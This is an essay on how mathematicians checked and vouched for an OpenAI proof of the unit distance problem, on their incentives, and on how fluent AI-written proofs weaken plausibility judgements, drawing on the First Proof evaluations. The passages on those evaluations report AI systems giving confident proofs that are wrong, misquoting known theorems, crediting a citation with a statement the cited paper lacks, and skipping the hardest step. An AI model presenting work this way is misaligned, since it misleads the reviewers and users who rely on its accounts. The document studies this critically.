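The group also changed the proof, which is better evidence of checking than any of their comments. The model had built its towers of fields in steps of degree three. After a suggestion from Wang, the mathematicians used steps of degree two, which are a little simpler to write down. The model had also used many different primes once each, and Sawin noticed that a single prime used many times would do. The version in the companion paper uses the prime 101 in this way, with fields built from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. It gives δ ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture.

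A mathematician who replaces a step in a proof has to know what the next step needs from it, and is therefore more likely than someone who only reads the proof to notice if the original step doesn't provide it. The new proof also protects the theorem against some mistakes in the old one. If the model had made an error in its degree-three towers, the theorem would still follow from the degree-two version.

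The two proofs are not fully independent, because they follow the same plan and use the same theory of towers. Sawin changed more because he wanted a reasonably large exponent and so sharpened every step. His version is about as long as OpenAI's write-up. If the overall plan had a flaw, both the group and Sawin would have had to miss it while reworking the proof.

Other mathematicians quickly began to use the result. Senger (2026) released old unfinished work, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, a week after the announcement because of the new interest. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a web page that tracks the records, lists improvements up to about 1.036 but marks everything after Sawin's 1.014 as unverified.

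Such follow-up work does not always test the results it builds on. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) searches by computer for better values to put into Sawin's formula. Its author, who says they are not a specialist in algebraic number theory, takes the formula from Sawin's preprint, and the search would run the same way if the formula were wrong.

By June there was a check that did not depend on the nine signatories. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line Lean version of the main theorem. This version assumes two older results about towers, whose statements its developers compared with the original sources by hand. A separate Lean version, about twice as long, relies on the same two results.

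Wang thinks that the human checking went smoothly because the argument can be written in a few pages for anyone who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory. He suspects that people would have been less willing to check a longer proof in detail. The unit distance result is therefore an unusually easy case. Its statement is also simple, and several people who knew the tools found the result interesting enough to spend a weekend on.

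### Two theories of who can judge

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do research in a field, while those with interactional expertise can discuss it fluently with the researchers but can't do it themselves, a skill they usually learn through long conversation. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in 2006 he tested his own command of their language. He and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine specialists compared the answers. Seven could not tell who was the physicist, and two thought it was Collins.

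The distinction fits Litt and Gowers quite well. Litt has contributory expertise in the towers, but says he knew little of the unit distance problem's history. Gowers has done research in combinatorics for most of his life and has limited interactional expertise in the number theory. He explains clearly how one might move from Erdős's grid to other number fields, but writes that he must leave the detailed properties those fields must have to somebody else. He knew enough to ask Sawin what hint would have helped an expert at that point, but not enough to judge whether the answer was right.

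Collins and Evans are less helpful for deciding how much the other endorsements are worth. Wood had the contributory expertise to check the proof, but that does not show how much of it she checked. Their two main categories also do not quite cover Gowers's quick opinion, which he based on long experience of what counts as a major theorem in mathematics generally. In later work, Collins and Evans call this referred expertise, meaning experience from one field applied to another. It is well suited to judging whether a paper belongs in the *Annals* but of little use for finding a faulty lemma.

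For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of twelve panels that award research funding in the social sciences and humanities. The panellists came from different disciplines, and one of their unwritten rules was to defer to whoever knew most about the subject of a proposal. A historian who disliked an anthropology proposal would usually give way to the anthropologist.

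If Lamont's rule holds for mathematicians, the signatories should have deferred to whoever was nearest the subject, and they did. Because this result involved two subjects, they deferred to each other. Gowers openly left the number theory to people like Litt and Sawin, while Litt openly left the question of the result's significance to people like Alon and Gowers.

Lamont's panels show why that openness matters. A panel has to agree on a single list of winners, so if four members defer to the fifth, the applicant hears that five scholars approved the proposal when only one judged its substance. The jointly signed proof in the companion paper has the same weakness. The individual sections largely fix this, because readers can see where each person stopped checking. The comparison is limited, because a funding panel often has only one member who knows the subject, and no proof to check if it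 doubts that member's opinion. Several signatories of the companion paper knew the number theory, and any of them could have challenged Litt by pointing to a line in the proof.

### Taking names off the paper

Some signatories of the companion paper did not check the number theory. Alon and Gowers are the clearest cases, since neither claims to have done so. Their endorsements add almost no evidence that the theorem is true, because they were about as likely to endorse it whether or not Litt and Sawin had missed an error. The odds calculated earlier would therefore be nearly the same without them.

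The same reader loses much of the testimony about the result's importance. Alon reports that Erdős often mentioned the problem in lectures, and believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry has thought about it. Gowers compares the proof with what the *Annals* publishes and with earlier AI proofs. The reader would still have Bloom and Tsimerman, who both call the result impressive, but Bloom is more reserved. He thinks some people in the field may be disappointed, because a counterexample of this kind brings no powerful new geometric tools.

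A stricter reader might count only Litt and Sawin, the two people who say plainly that they went through the argument. This would weaken the evidence for correctness, because some of the other five probably did check the number theory. It is impossible to say by how much, since they do not say how closely they read. Very little evidence for the result's importance would remain. Litt finds the result exciting but leaves the subject to others, and Sawin told Gizmodo that the next AI proof to make the news would probably be "less exciting than it sounds".

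Some of the lost evidence about importance is easy to replace. A 2005 textbook called the unit distance problem possibly the best known in combinatorial geometry, Erdős was offering $500 for a solution by 1995, and Bloom put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems in April 2026, a month before the announcement. All of this was on record before OpenAI had a result to promote, and it shows that the problem was important. But only someone who has read the solution can judge how much there is to learn from it.

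If the paper had included only Alon and Gowers, it would have had two eminent names and warm praise, but nobody who claimed to have checked the number theory. Many readers would not have noticed the difference. The Live Science headline says that mathematicians verified the result, and the article quotes Gowers's quick opinion at length without mentioning Litt or Sawin.

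## What experts gain and risk by agreeing

Nine mathematicians agreed to write about the unit distance proof, and some of them gave up a weekend to do so. Their own accounts suggest they had several motives. The motive matters to readers because someone who wanted to improve the proof must have read it closely, while someone who wanted to comment on the state of AI may not have.

### Why the mathematicians took part

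Curiosity is a large part of why experts agree. After quickly checking the proof, Daniel Litt spent much of the following weekend "nerd-sniped", as he puts it in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, meaning that he couldn't leave the problem alone. Jacob Tsimerman had earlier looked for a counterexample himself and had thought of using fields of ever higher degree, as the model did, but found the idea "very scary".

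Will Sawin gained a paper from his early access to OpenAI's result. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's email reached him on a Friday night or Saturday morning, and by Monday he had decided to write up an improved version. He told OpenAI, which had no objection. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) notes that OpenAI let several mathematicians see the result before it published their reactions. Other mathematicians could start improving the exponent on May 20, when the announcement already included Sawin's value of 0.014.

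Timothy Gowers had a different kind of research interest. He runs a group at Cambridge that works on automatic theorem proving and has been trying to say what makes a problem difficult. One of its ideas is to measure a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Gowers spends most of his comment trying this out on the unit distance proof, and guesses that the series would be fairly short.

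Several people also wanted to correct what others were saying. Sawin told Gizmodo that he had seen some people assume human mathematics was over and others that the AI had done nothing, and that the truth was somewhere in between. Melanie Matchett Wood warns in the companion paper that one success does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. She thinks it will often be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

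People may find it easier to admit to curiosity or public duty than to wanting their name in a famous announcement. But some experts' actions support their accounts. Sawin did write a paper, and Wood criticised the AI's paper for not citing earlier work, which someone hoping to please OpenAI had little reason to do.

### Fees and confidentiality

The companion paper's acknowledgements list research grants and fellowships, including support from the Astera Foundation for Gowers's work on theorem proving. They neither mention nor rule out a fee from OpenAI or a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's announcement gives no terms either. According to Scientific American, the company privately contacted the mathematicians to solicit their comments, which they wrote without its direct involvement. OpenAI presumably expected them to keep quiet until the announcement, but readers cannot tell whether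 anyone signed an agreement or was paid, which one sentence in the acknowledgements would have settled.

Gowers and Wood later joined a group that did publish its terms. In September 2026 OpenAI had a new internal model that, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company wanted advice on how to release the results, so it approached some mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI to form an independent group instead, AGMAI, which has nine members and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that members accept no payment, will publish their recommendations and have no power over any company's decisions.

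Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that the institute provides the group's legal and technical support. Members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whose advice they seek, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". Because of those requirements, a member with doubts about an unreleased result may have to keep them private. Hairer says the group's main aim is to represent the interests of mathematicians, and admits that it may do a terrible job. Wood gives a similar reason in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), saying she wants to work for the future of mathematics by advising any AI company that needs it.

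An expert can also benefit from a laboratory without receiving a fee. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) describes a scheme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000 people. The scheme is part of a $250 million programme to support science. A researcher who relies on free access may be a little slower to criticise the company that provides it, even though the access is not payment for praise.

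### The cycle of credibility

Most of what an expert gains by vouching for an OpenAI result may be something other than money. In a study of a Salk Institute laboratory published in 1979, the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar distinguished two things that people call credit. One is reward, such as a prize for past work. The other is credibility, which lets a scientist do her next piece of work because colleagues believe her results, funders support her and people return her calls.

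Latour and Woolgar described scientists as investors who convert credibility from one form into another. Money pays for equipment, which produces data. The data support an argument, which becomes a paper. The paper brings prestige and perhaps a better job, and these attract more money. A successful scientist keeps repeating this cycle, preferably faster each time.

One scientist in their study had done something very like endorsing. He had risked some of his own credibility by supporting another researcher's early results when many people thought they were garbage. He benefited from this, because the researcher, a "big shot" in his field, now invited him to meetings where he could meet new people and pick up ideas.

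This differs from how mathematicians often describe themselves. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, told the *New York Times* that mathematics is one of the few successful examples of a "gift economy". New Savanna's *Mathematicians are concerned that exploitation by the AI industry threatens the long-term …* (2026) excerpts the interview. Latour and Woolgar rejected this description for the scientists they studied, who read each other's papers because they needed reliable information for their own work. Sawin's weekend fits either description, because he gave everyone a better theorem and also gained a paper.

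OpenAI had money and computing power, but mathematicians had reason to be wary after its staff made mistaken claims about Erdős problems in 2025. The nine mathematicians' comments helped give the company credibility that it could not easily buy. In its announcement, OpenAI quotes Gowers, Bloom and others, then argues that a model whose work "survives expert scrutiny" has abilities that would also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. If customers and investors accept this, their money can pay for more computing power, which can produce more results.

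The mathematicians gained attention, and some gained more contact with OpenAI. Litt gave a talk at a meeting the company held for mathematicians in August, and Gowers and Wood now advise it. They were already eminent, so they might have received these invitations anyway.

Latour and Woolgar point out that their model does not depend on anyone's motives. A mathematician who cares only about number fields goes through the same cycle as one who wants to be famous. A reader can therefore use the model without accusing anyone of bad faith, but can't use it to determine anyone's motives in a particular case.

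Mathematicians earn their credibility from colleagues, who may well notice a mistake, but the company uses that credibility mainly with people who would not notice one.

### How sure an expert needs to be

A small model shows how these gains and risks affect what an endorsement is worth. Let b be everything an expert gains by agreeing, such as early access, a paper, attention or the satisfaction of informing the public. Let c be what she loses if the result turns out to be wrong, and let p be her own estimate of the chance that it is wrong. If she gets b either way, agreeing is worthwhile for her when

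b > p × c

which means that p must be below b/c. Her confidence in the result must therefore be above 1 − b/c.

Suppose b is 1 and c is 10, because she would be saying flatly that the proof is correct and an error would embarrass her badly. She then needs to be more than 90% sure. If she instead says that the proof "looks very promising, though I haven't been through the details", she can point to the second half of that sentence if the proof fails. That might reduce c to 2, and she then needs to be only 50% sure. If the hedge is so thorough that c falls below b, she can agree without any confidence in the result.

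This matters to readers because they learn about the result from her decision to speak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that laboratories ask the geometer from the tiling example about 100 proofs. She is 95% sure that 40 of them are correct, 60% sure of another 30, and about 13% sure of the other 30. If her confidence is accurate, about 60 of the proofs are correct: 38 from the first group, 18 from the second and 4 from the third. A reader who knows only that she has looked at a proof would therefore give it a 60% chance of being correct.

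| What she does | Proofs she speaks for | Correct | Reader's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only flat statements (c = 10) | 40 | 38 | 0.95 |
| Makes only hedged statements (c = 2) | 70 | 56 | 0.80 |
| Hedges only where she would not make a flat statement | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |

In the last case, the reader learns nothing new from the expert's hedged praise about whether the result is correct, because she would have said plainly that it was correct if she had been sure.

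Hedged praise therefore carries little risk for the expert and should persuade readers less. If b were always the same, hedging would always be the better choice for the expert, so an expert who praises a result without hedging must have another reason. The laboratory may have asked for a verdict, as OpenAI asked Litt, or the expert may want to be useful.

A hedge weakens an expert's endorsement only on the claim it covers. Gowers had left the number theory to others, so he would have lost little if it had contained a mistake. But he called the problem important without hedging, and he would have looked foolish to his colleagues in combinatorics, who know it well, if the problem had been minor.

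The model also applies only if someone will find the error. That was likely for the unit distance proof, which is short and which many people wanted to read. An error in a long proof in a field few people follow may go unnoticed for years, so an expert who cares only about her reputation could endorse such a proof on much weaker grounds with little risk.

### Costs that come even if the result is right

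Some colleagues disapprove of helping AI companies at all, however good the mathematics is. In *News, rumors, gossip*, an August 2026 post in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, Harris reports that a speaker at a conference in Utah told him at least five of the young participants thought colleagues who work with AI laboratories deserve to be shamed. About 100 students and early-career researchers were there, and the account is second-hand. Harris assumes that the attitude is widespread, but he has no count. He also mentions Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech who urges mathematicians to refuse all gifts and partnerships from AI companies.

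In the model, disapproval reduces what the expert gains. If it cancels half of b, she needs to be 95% sure to make the flat statement and 75% sure to make the hedged one. This makes her choosier, which could help readers, but an expert for whom the disapproval outweighs the gain will refuse every time, even when the result is certain. The people who agree to comment will then tend to be those most comfortable with AI companies.

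A laboratory's later behaviour can also embarrass experts who have publicly vouched for its results. Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that some mathematicians objected to how OpenAI released ten more results in August.

The advisory group faced a similar difficulty in October, when OpenAI released its hundreds of manuscripts and said that it had been consulting the group and had drawn on its advice. *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the statement. The group's members had not endorsed any of the proofs, but a casual reader of the statement could easily have thought they had. *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, lists places where OpenAI had not followed the group's advice. The group's first request was that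 companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on their proprietary models, but OpenAI had continued. It had also published the model's reasoning for only ten of the manuscripts. The group replied that the mathematical community would have to judge how well OpenAI had followed its recommendations.

### Mathematicians' comments and the sale of shares

Harris had criticised the nine commentators soon after the unit distance announcement, in Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Under new stock exchange rules, funds that track the market would have to buy their shares soon afterwards, so anyone with an ordinary pension would have a stake in the companies. Harris thought the nine had missed an exceptional opportunity to discuss the politics of AI. He gave some credit to Victor Wang, who had asked whether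 mathematicians who post their work freely want AI companies to make money from it. Wood had urged caution about the result but not the industry, and Gowers had mentioned the environment only in a parenthesis.

Harris objects to how the comments are used, though he does not claim that anything in them was false. He put the objection more strongly to the news agency AFP, according to Mind Matters, saying that the main laboratories are in "a competition to the death" and are using mathematics to attract investment. In an exchange with readers on Silicon Reckoner, he explained that by "vouching" he means press releases and favourable news stories that quote distinguished mathematicians. He wrote that these are enough to reach investors and that the mathematical community is "merely a bystander".

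The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that any investor was persuaded. The announcement is better evidence for part of what Harris says, because OpenAI openly uses the experts' scrutiny of one proof to argue for its models' abilities in other fields.

Harris also co-wrote, with fifteen others, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on June 2, 2026, less than two weeks after the announcement. They had been working on it since a conference in Leiden the previous September, so it was not simply a response to the unit distance result. The declaration lists values that they think AI threatens, including the principle that anyone should be able to verify a proof without proprietary knowledge or equipment. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have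 signed it. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, names Peter Scholze and Terence Tao among the declaration's supporters.

The declaration objects to companies that announce results in press releases "on market timelines", before other mathematicians have evaluated them. It says such publicity misleadingly treats success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's general reasoning. It advises policymakers to consult experts and not rely on press releases, because the industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do. The declaration also acknowledges that companies have offered some mathematicians well-paid jobs, computing resources and interesting problems at a time when universities are short of money. It asks that anyone who works with a company remain free to speak openly about that company's policies.

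The unit distance announcement only partly fits this description. OpenAI published a full proof the same day and had asked outside experts to check it first, although no journal had refereed it. Rodrigo Ochigame, another of the declaration's authors, told the *New York Times* that the company had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing resources. That is slightly overstated, since OpenAI's paper reprints the prompt.

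The declaration also says that mathematicians have a responsibility to explain AI results to the public, especially in their own subfields, where judging a result takes specialised knowledge. This supports Litt, who vouched for the number theory, and Alon, who explained why the problem mattered. It offers less support to an expert who comments on a proof from a field she doesn't know.

Critics of the declaration often complain that it says too little about the benefits of AI. Harris finds this annoying, because the news media have been promoting those benefits for years. His co-author Ursula Martin was more conciliatory, calling what companies can achieve with the technology "absolutely extraordinary" and saying the authors were challenging the framing and behaviour around it.

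Others dispute the claim about motives. A mathematician who writes from inside the industry replied to Harris that the idea of laboratories solving mathematics as a marketing gimmick did not match their experience of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Another reader of Silicon Reckoner said the companies are trying to develop general capabilities, not specifically to solve mathematics. Both may be right, and Ochigame says much the same about the companies' aims. Harris's worry still applies, because if mathematics is a step towards a general product, a mathematician's praise for a proof can also help sell it.

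The most clarifying reply in the dispute came from a reader who doubted that mathematicians had been vouching for AI models at all. According to this reader, mathematicians had said that AI is surprisingly good at solving mathematical problems, but companies would like customers to hear that mathematicians endorse the accuracy and reliability of AI models. The reader considered only the first claim true and said companies had promoted it as if it were the second. Harris answered, "Yes, that's exactly the point."

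An expert has little control over how her words are quoted once they are public. The main text of OpenAI's announcement quotes Gowers calling the result a milestone but omits his remark that he could not assess the proof in detail. It also quotes a whole paragraph in which Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to whether the proof teaches mathematicians something new, and stops just before the paragraph with his reservations.

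## When looking right stands in for being checked

An expert who agrees to comment on an AI result may have only a day or two, which is rarely long enough to check a difficult proof. She can still say whether it looks right.

An expert who reads all sixty pages of a proof but doesn't know enough to notice a mistake has only judged its plausibility, because she would have formed the same opinion of a wrong proof. Someone who opens one cited paper and finds that it doesn't contain the theorem the proof relies on has done less work, but has verified that the proof has a gap.

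Plausibility judgements save a lot of time, and journals could not manage without them. But they depend on signs that are more common in correct work than in wrong work, and AI systems can produce some of those signs whether or not the work is correct.

### When a plausibility judgement is sound

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the proofs a mathematician receives from strangers are correct. Of the correct ones, 90% read as though the author knows the field, compared with 15% of the wrong ones. When she sees a proof that reads this way, her probability that it is correct rises from 50% to about 86% without her having to follow the argument.

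Her judgement is sound if those percentages hold for the proofs she is now looking at and she presents it as an estimate. Even then, about one in seven of the proofs that read well will be wrong, and anyone who hears her say "it looks right to me" should allow for that.

Besides style, she can consider how the claim fits with known results. If the argument would also settle a second famous problem, it probably contains a mistake. She can also consider the track records of the author and the problem. An author who has proved hard theorems before is more likely to have proved another, and a new attempt at a problem that no one has been able to solve has probably failed too.

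### Why AI-written proofs weaken the signs

Style used to be informative because it was hard to fake. Learning to write like an algebraic number theorist takes a person years, during which they also learn to avoid many mistakes. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, and emphasised the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he adds. A language model learns the style from published papers and can write in it whether or not the argument works.

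In the example, suppose that 95% of an AI system's correct proofs and 90% of its wrong ones read well. The ratio falls from 6 to about 1.06, and the mathematician's probability moves only from 0.50 to 0.51. If she doesn't know that an AI system wrote the proof, she will keep using the old ratio and arrive at 0.86. Johannes Schmitt, one of the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that some people publish long, technical manuscripts outside their own field without mentioning AI, although the writing shows typical signs of it.

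Selection can make appearance an even weaker sign of correctness. If a laboratory generates several attempts at a problem and publishes the most convincing, it discards the wrong proofs that look wrong and keeps any that look right. The published proofs may well be correct more often as a result, but their appearance is less useful for telling which ones are correct.

AI systems also make mistakes in places where experienced readers don't expect them. The referees in Greiffenhagen's study skipped the parts they thought they could prove themselves, which is reasonable if the author is a competent human. But according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, AI systems often cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial error deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician, described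 a reader's reaction to finding one: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Martin Hairer, who has also worked on testing these systems, made a similar complaint to the *Washington Post*, saying that it takes "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right" (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*).

If this argument is correct, fluent writing should be weak evidence that an AI proof is right, though other signs might still work. The argument matters only if readers rely on signs like fluency when they judge research. Long before language models were any good, psychologists had evidence that readers do.

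### Experiments with irrelevant science and mathematics

Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each with an explanation that was either good or only restated the phenomenon. Some explanations of each kind included a remark about the brain that did not improve the logic. Readers rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3.

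Among 81 adults with no training in the subject, the irrelevant remark raised the average rating of the bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16. It hardly changed the average rating of the good ones (0.86 to 0.90). The 22 students taking an introductory course in cognitive neuroscience were also more satisfied with explanations that included the remark. The 48 neuroscience experts were not more satisfied with these explanations, and they rated good explanations lower when the remark was included.

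In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one abstract, with an equation that made no sense there. Participants tended to judge the research better if its abstract had the equation. Eriksson did not find the effect among those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

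In both experiments, the people who could judge the irrelevant material were not impressed by it, which is reassuring about specialists. It is less clear how a near-specialist would respond, because she has an expert's general training but may know no more about a particular lemma than Weisberg's students knew about the brain. Neither experiment included anyone like her, and participants judged only how good or satisfying a result seemed, not whether it was true.

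Some evidence also suggests that the signs of quality have changed. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, analysed about 2.1 million papers posted on three preprint sites between 2018 and mid-2024. They used patterns in the wording of abstracts to estimate which papers had involved AI, and measured how complex the writing was. They treated later publication in a journal or conference as a rough indicator of quality. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers.

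That result is stronger than the argument requires, since a sign that had merely stopped working would show no relationship at all. Perhaps people with weak findings relied most heavily on AI to make their work sound impressive. Referees may also have started to recognise AI prose and disliked it, in which case publication partly measures their taste in writing. The study can't fully separate these explanations, and software that guesses whether AI helped to write an abstract makes mistakes. Most of the papers report experiments or data, so the study provides little evidence about proofs.

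### The first round of First Proof

The best evidence on proofs comes from First Proof, a series of tests that mathematicians began in February 2026. Eleven of them chose ten lemmas (small theorems used to prove larger ones) from their own unpublished work. According to *First Proof* (2026), they wanted to find out whether AI systems could answer research-level questions without an expert's help. They already had the proofs but kept them secret for a week while anyone could try the problems.

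The organisers had first tried the problems on publicly available models. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models produced a confident proof of every lemma, but only two of the proofs were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed.

OpenAI posted answers to all ten problems on February 14. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues believed six had "a high chance of being correct". By the time Howlett wrote about the answers that day, mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. On February 20, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five answers as probably correct, those to problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The company had at first thought its answer to problem 2 was likely correct too, but changed its mind because of the organisers'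 commentary and other people's analysis.

This was quite good as a forecast, since someone who gives six answers each a high chance of being correct should expect one to be wrong now and then. But a reader who took it to mean that OpenAI had solved six problems would have been proved wrong within a week.

OpenAI's account of how it got the answers also illustrates the selection problem. Staff sometimes suggested the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after hearing from experts. They passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, they used human judgement to pick the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a proper evaluation requires.

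Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, seemed to have solved six of the ten problems, though experts disagreed about one. Together, the two companies may have solved eight. Daniel Litt, who did not help set the test, told Scientific American that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

Nobody formally graded this round. According to Harvard University, the organisers had expected mathematicians to sort out the answers on a message board, but found some answers nearly impossible to vet. In June one organiser, Lauren Williams, still put the number of solved problems at "somewhere around six to eight". The ten problems were lemmas whose proofs fitted on five pages each. The people judging the answers also had correct proofs to compare them with, which an expert commenting on a newly announced theorem does not have.

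### How referees graded the second round

In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran the AI systems themselves so that nobody could help with the mathematics or choose among attempts. Four systems each had 24 hours to answer ten new problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were programs, built by university teams, that called publicly available models many times. One system lost an answer to a technical fault, which left 39 answers.

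Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard in June. The organisers gave each answer a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so the referees would not know which system had written it. Two or three referees graded each answer as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or a reject. Anthropic and OpenAI had donated money to the project, but a referee who wanted to please a donor would not have known which answer to favour.

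The grading rules separated correctness from style. If an answer was comprehensible and mathematically correct, referees could not grade it lower than "minor revisions", however badly it was written. If it contained an error, the revision was minor only if they judged that a mathematician in the field would fix it so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction. Otherwise it was major.

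Of the 39 answers, 17 passed. Five of those were essentially flawless and 12 needed minor revisions. Three other answers needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the remaining 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. The table compares how some of the answers read with what the referees found in them.

| Answer | How it read | What the referees found | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
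| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, problem 8 | Generally lucid | The most crucial step was missing | Reject |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, problem 5 | Like a complete proof | The key step misquoted a known theorem | Reject |
| UCLA's system, problem 6 | Technical, unmotivated and hard to check line by line | Correct and complete | Essentially flawless |
| UCLA's system, problem 7 | Far too long, with an undefined word used throughout | Correct | Minor revisions |
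| Princeton's system, problem 7 | Odd adverbs, and notation most mathematicians would call wrong | Correct | Minor revisions |
| Princeton's system, problem 8 | Some sentences the referees could not parse | An attempt to prove something false | Reject |

The first two rows support the argument about style, since a fluent answer could lack the one step that mattered. The last row suggests that style is still some guide to correctness. A proof with unintelligible sentences is still unlikely to be correct, and for problem 7 the answers whose style the referees liked best were among the flawless ones. These are selected cases, though, and the referees commented on the writing after working through the mathematics, which may have influenced their opinion of the writing.

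Other signs were more reliable. The referees repeatedly saw answers that covered the routine parts in great detail but gave little detail on the hardest step, sometimes only a phrase like "standard arguments". A near-specialist who knows where the difficulty lies can look for this, and can also look up the references. ChatGPT's answer to problem 4 relied on a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it was supposed to prove, and credited it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. Anyone who opened that paper could have seen that the proposition states no such thing.

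Some errors needed a specialist to find them. ChatGPT's answer to problem 5 cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, but the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", which in mathematics allows a negligibly small set of exceptions. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

People could also spot a suspect claim by comparing it with known results, but only if they knew those results. For problem 3, ChatGPT's answer depended on a lemma that it presented as a consequence of earlier papers. The referees noticed that a slightly weaker version of the lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open, so the lemma was very unlikely to be in the literature. Someone who didn't know the conjecture would have seen an ordinary-looking lemma with a citation.

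The referees also made plausibility judgements of their own, but did not accept them as proof. One answer to problem 8 depended on a "fact" that its citations did not support. After long thought, the referees decided that it was probably true. The answer still failed, because proving the fact would take substantial work that the system had not done.

An AI system's check may not be an adequate substitute for an expert's, though it is a tempting shortcut. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI judges with human experts on university-level proofs, and some of the AI judges gave higher marks than the experts. In *Even more on AI and math*, a mathematician describes having an AI-written proof for a problem that several people had been unable to solve for years. The mathematician and a colleague had the AI system look for faults in the proof, partly by testing many examples, and it found none. The mathematician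 came to suspect that the proof was correct, but did not treat this as a check, and decided that it would be easier to prove the result from scratch than to understand the AI's proof.

### Confidence and track record in the third round

In the second round, some failing answers were labelled as incomplete, but others were presented as full proofs, and the referees had to find the gap. To discourage this, the organisers set the scoring for the third round, whose results came out on October 14, 2026, so that a wrong answer could score below zero, while a blank or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation.

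*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results for the five systems. ProofCouncil, a university system that had also done best in June, got nine of the ten problems right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege declined to answer five problems, so three of its five submitted answers were correct.

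Such records are probably the best basis for judging whether an AI proof is plausible. If an expert knows that a system got nine out of ten similar problems right, she has good reason to expect its next answer to be correct, and a better reason than how well the answer is written. But ten problems are a small sample, and the mathematicians who contributed them had proofs of at most twelve pages. The record is much weaker evidence about a two-hundred-page proof of a famous conjecture, or about a system that a company runs privately without publishing its failures. The rounds also used different problems and scoring, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling them into a single success rate.

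### A forecast about magic squares

People can also write proofs that look right but aren't. Fukui's paper on magic squares is a useful example because the gap in its proof is easy to explain. A journal's reviewer declined the paper because proofs of this problem almost always fail.

The argument was organized by how many different primes of a certain type divide the entries of the square. When Fukui rewrote it in Lean, it worked for up to two such primes but failed at the step to larger numbers of them. At that step, the manuscript showed that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but the argument needed the stronger claim that their values are never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, yet at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

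Fukui had moved from one claim to the other without noticing. Lean required Fukui to write down exactly what the last step assumed, rather than pointing to the mistake as a referee might have. Fukui then saw that nothing in the sixty pages proved the assumption. It may still be true, so the problem remains open.

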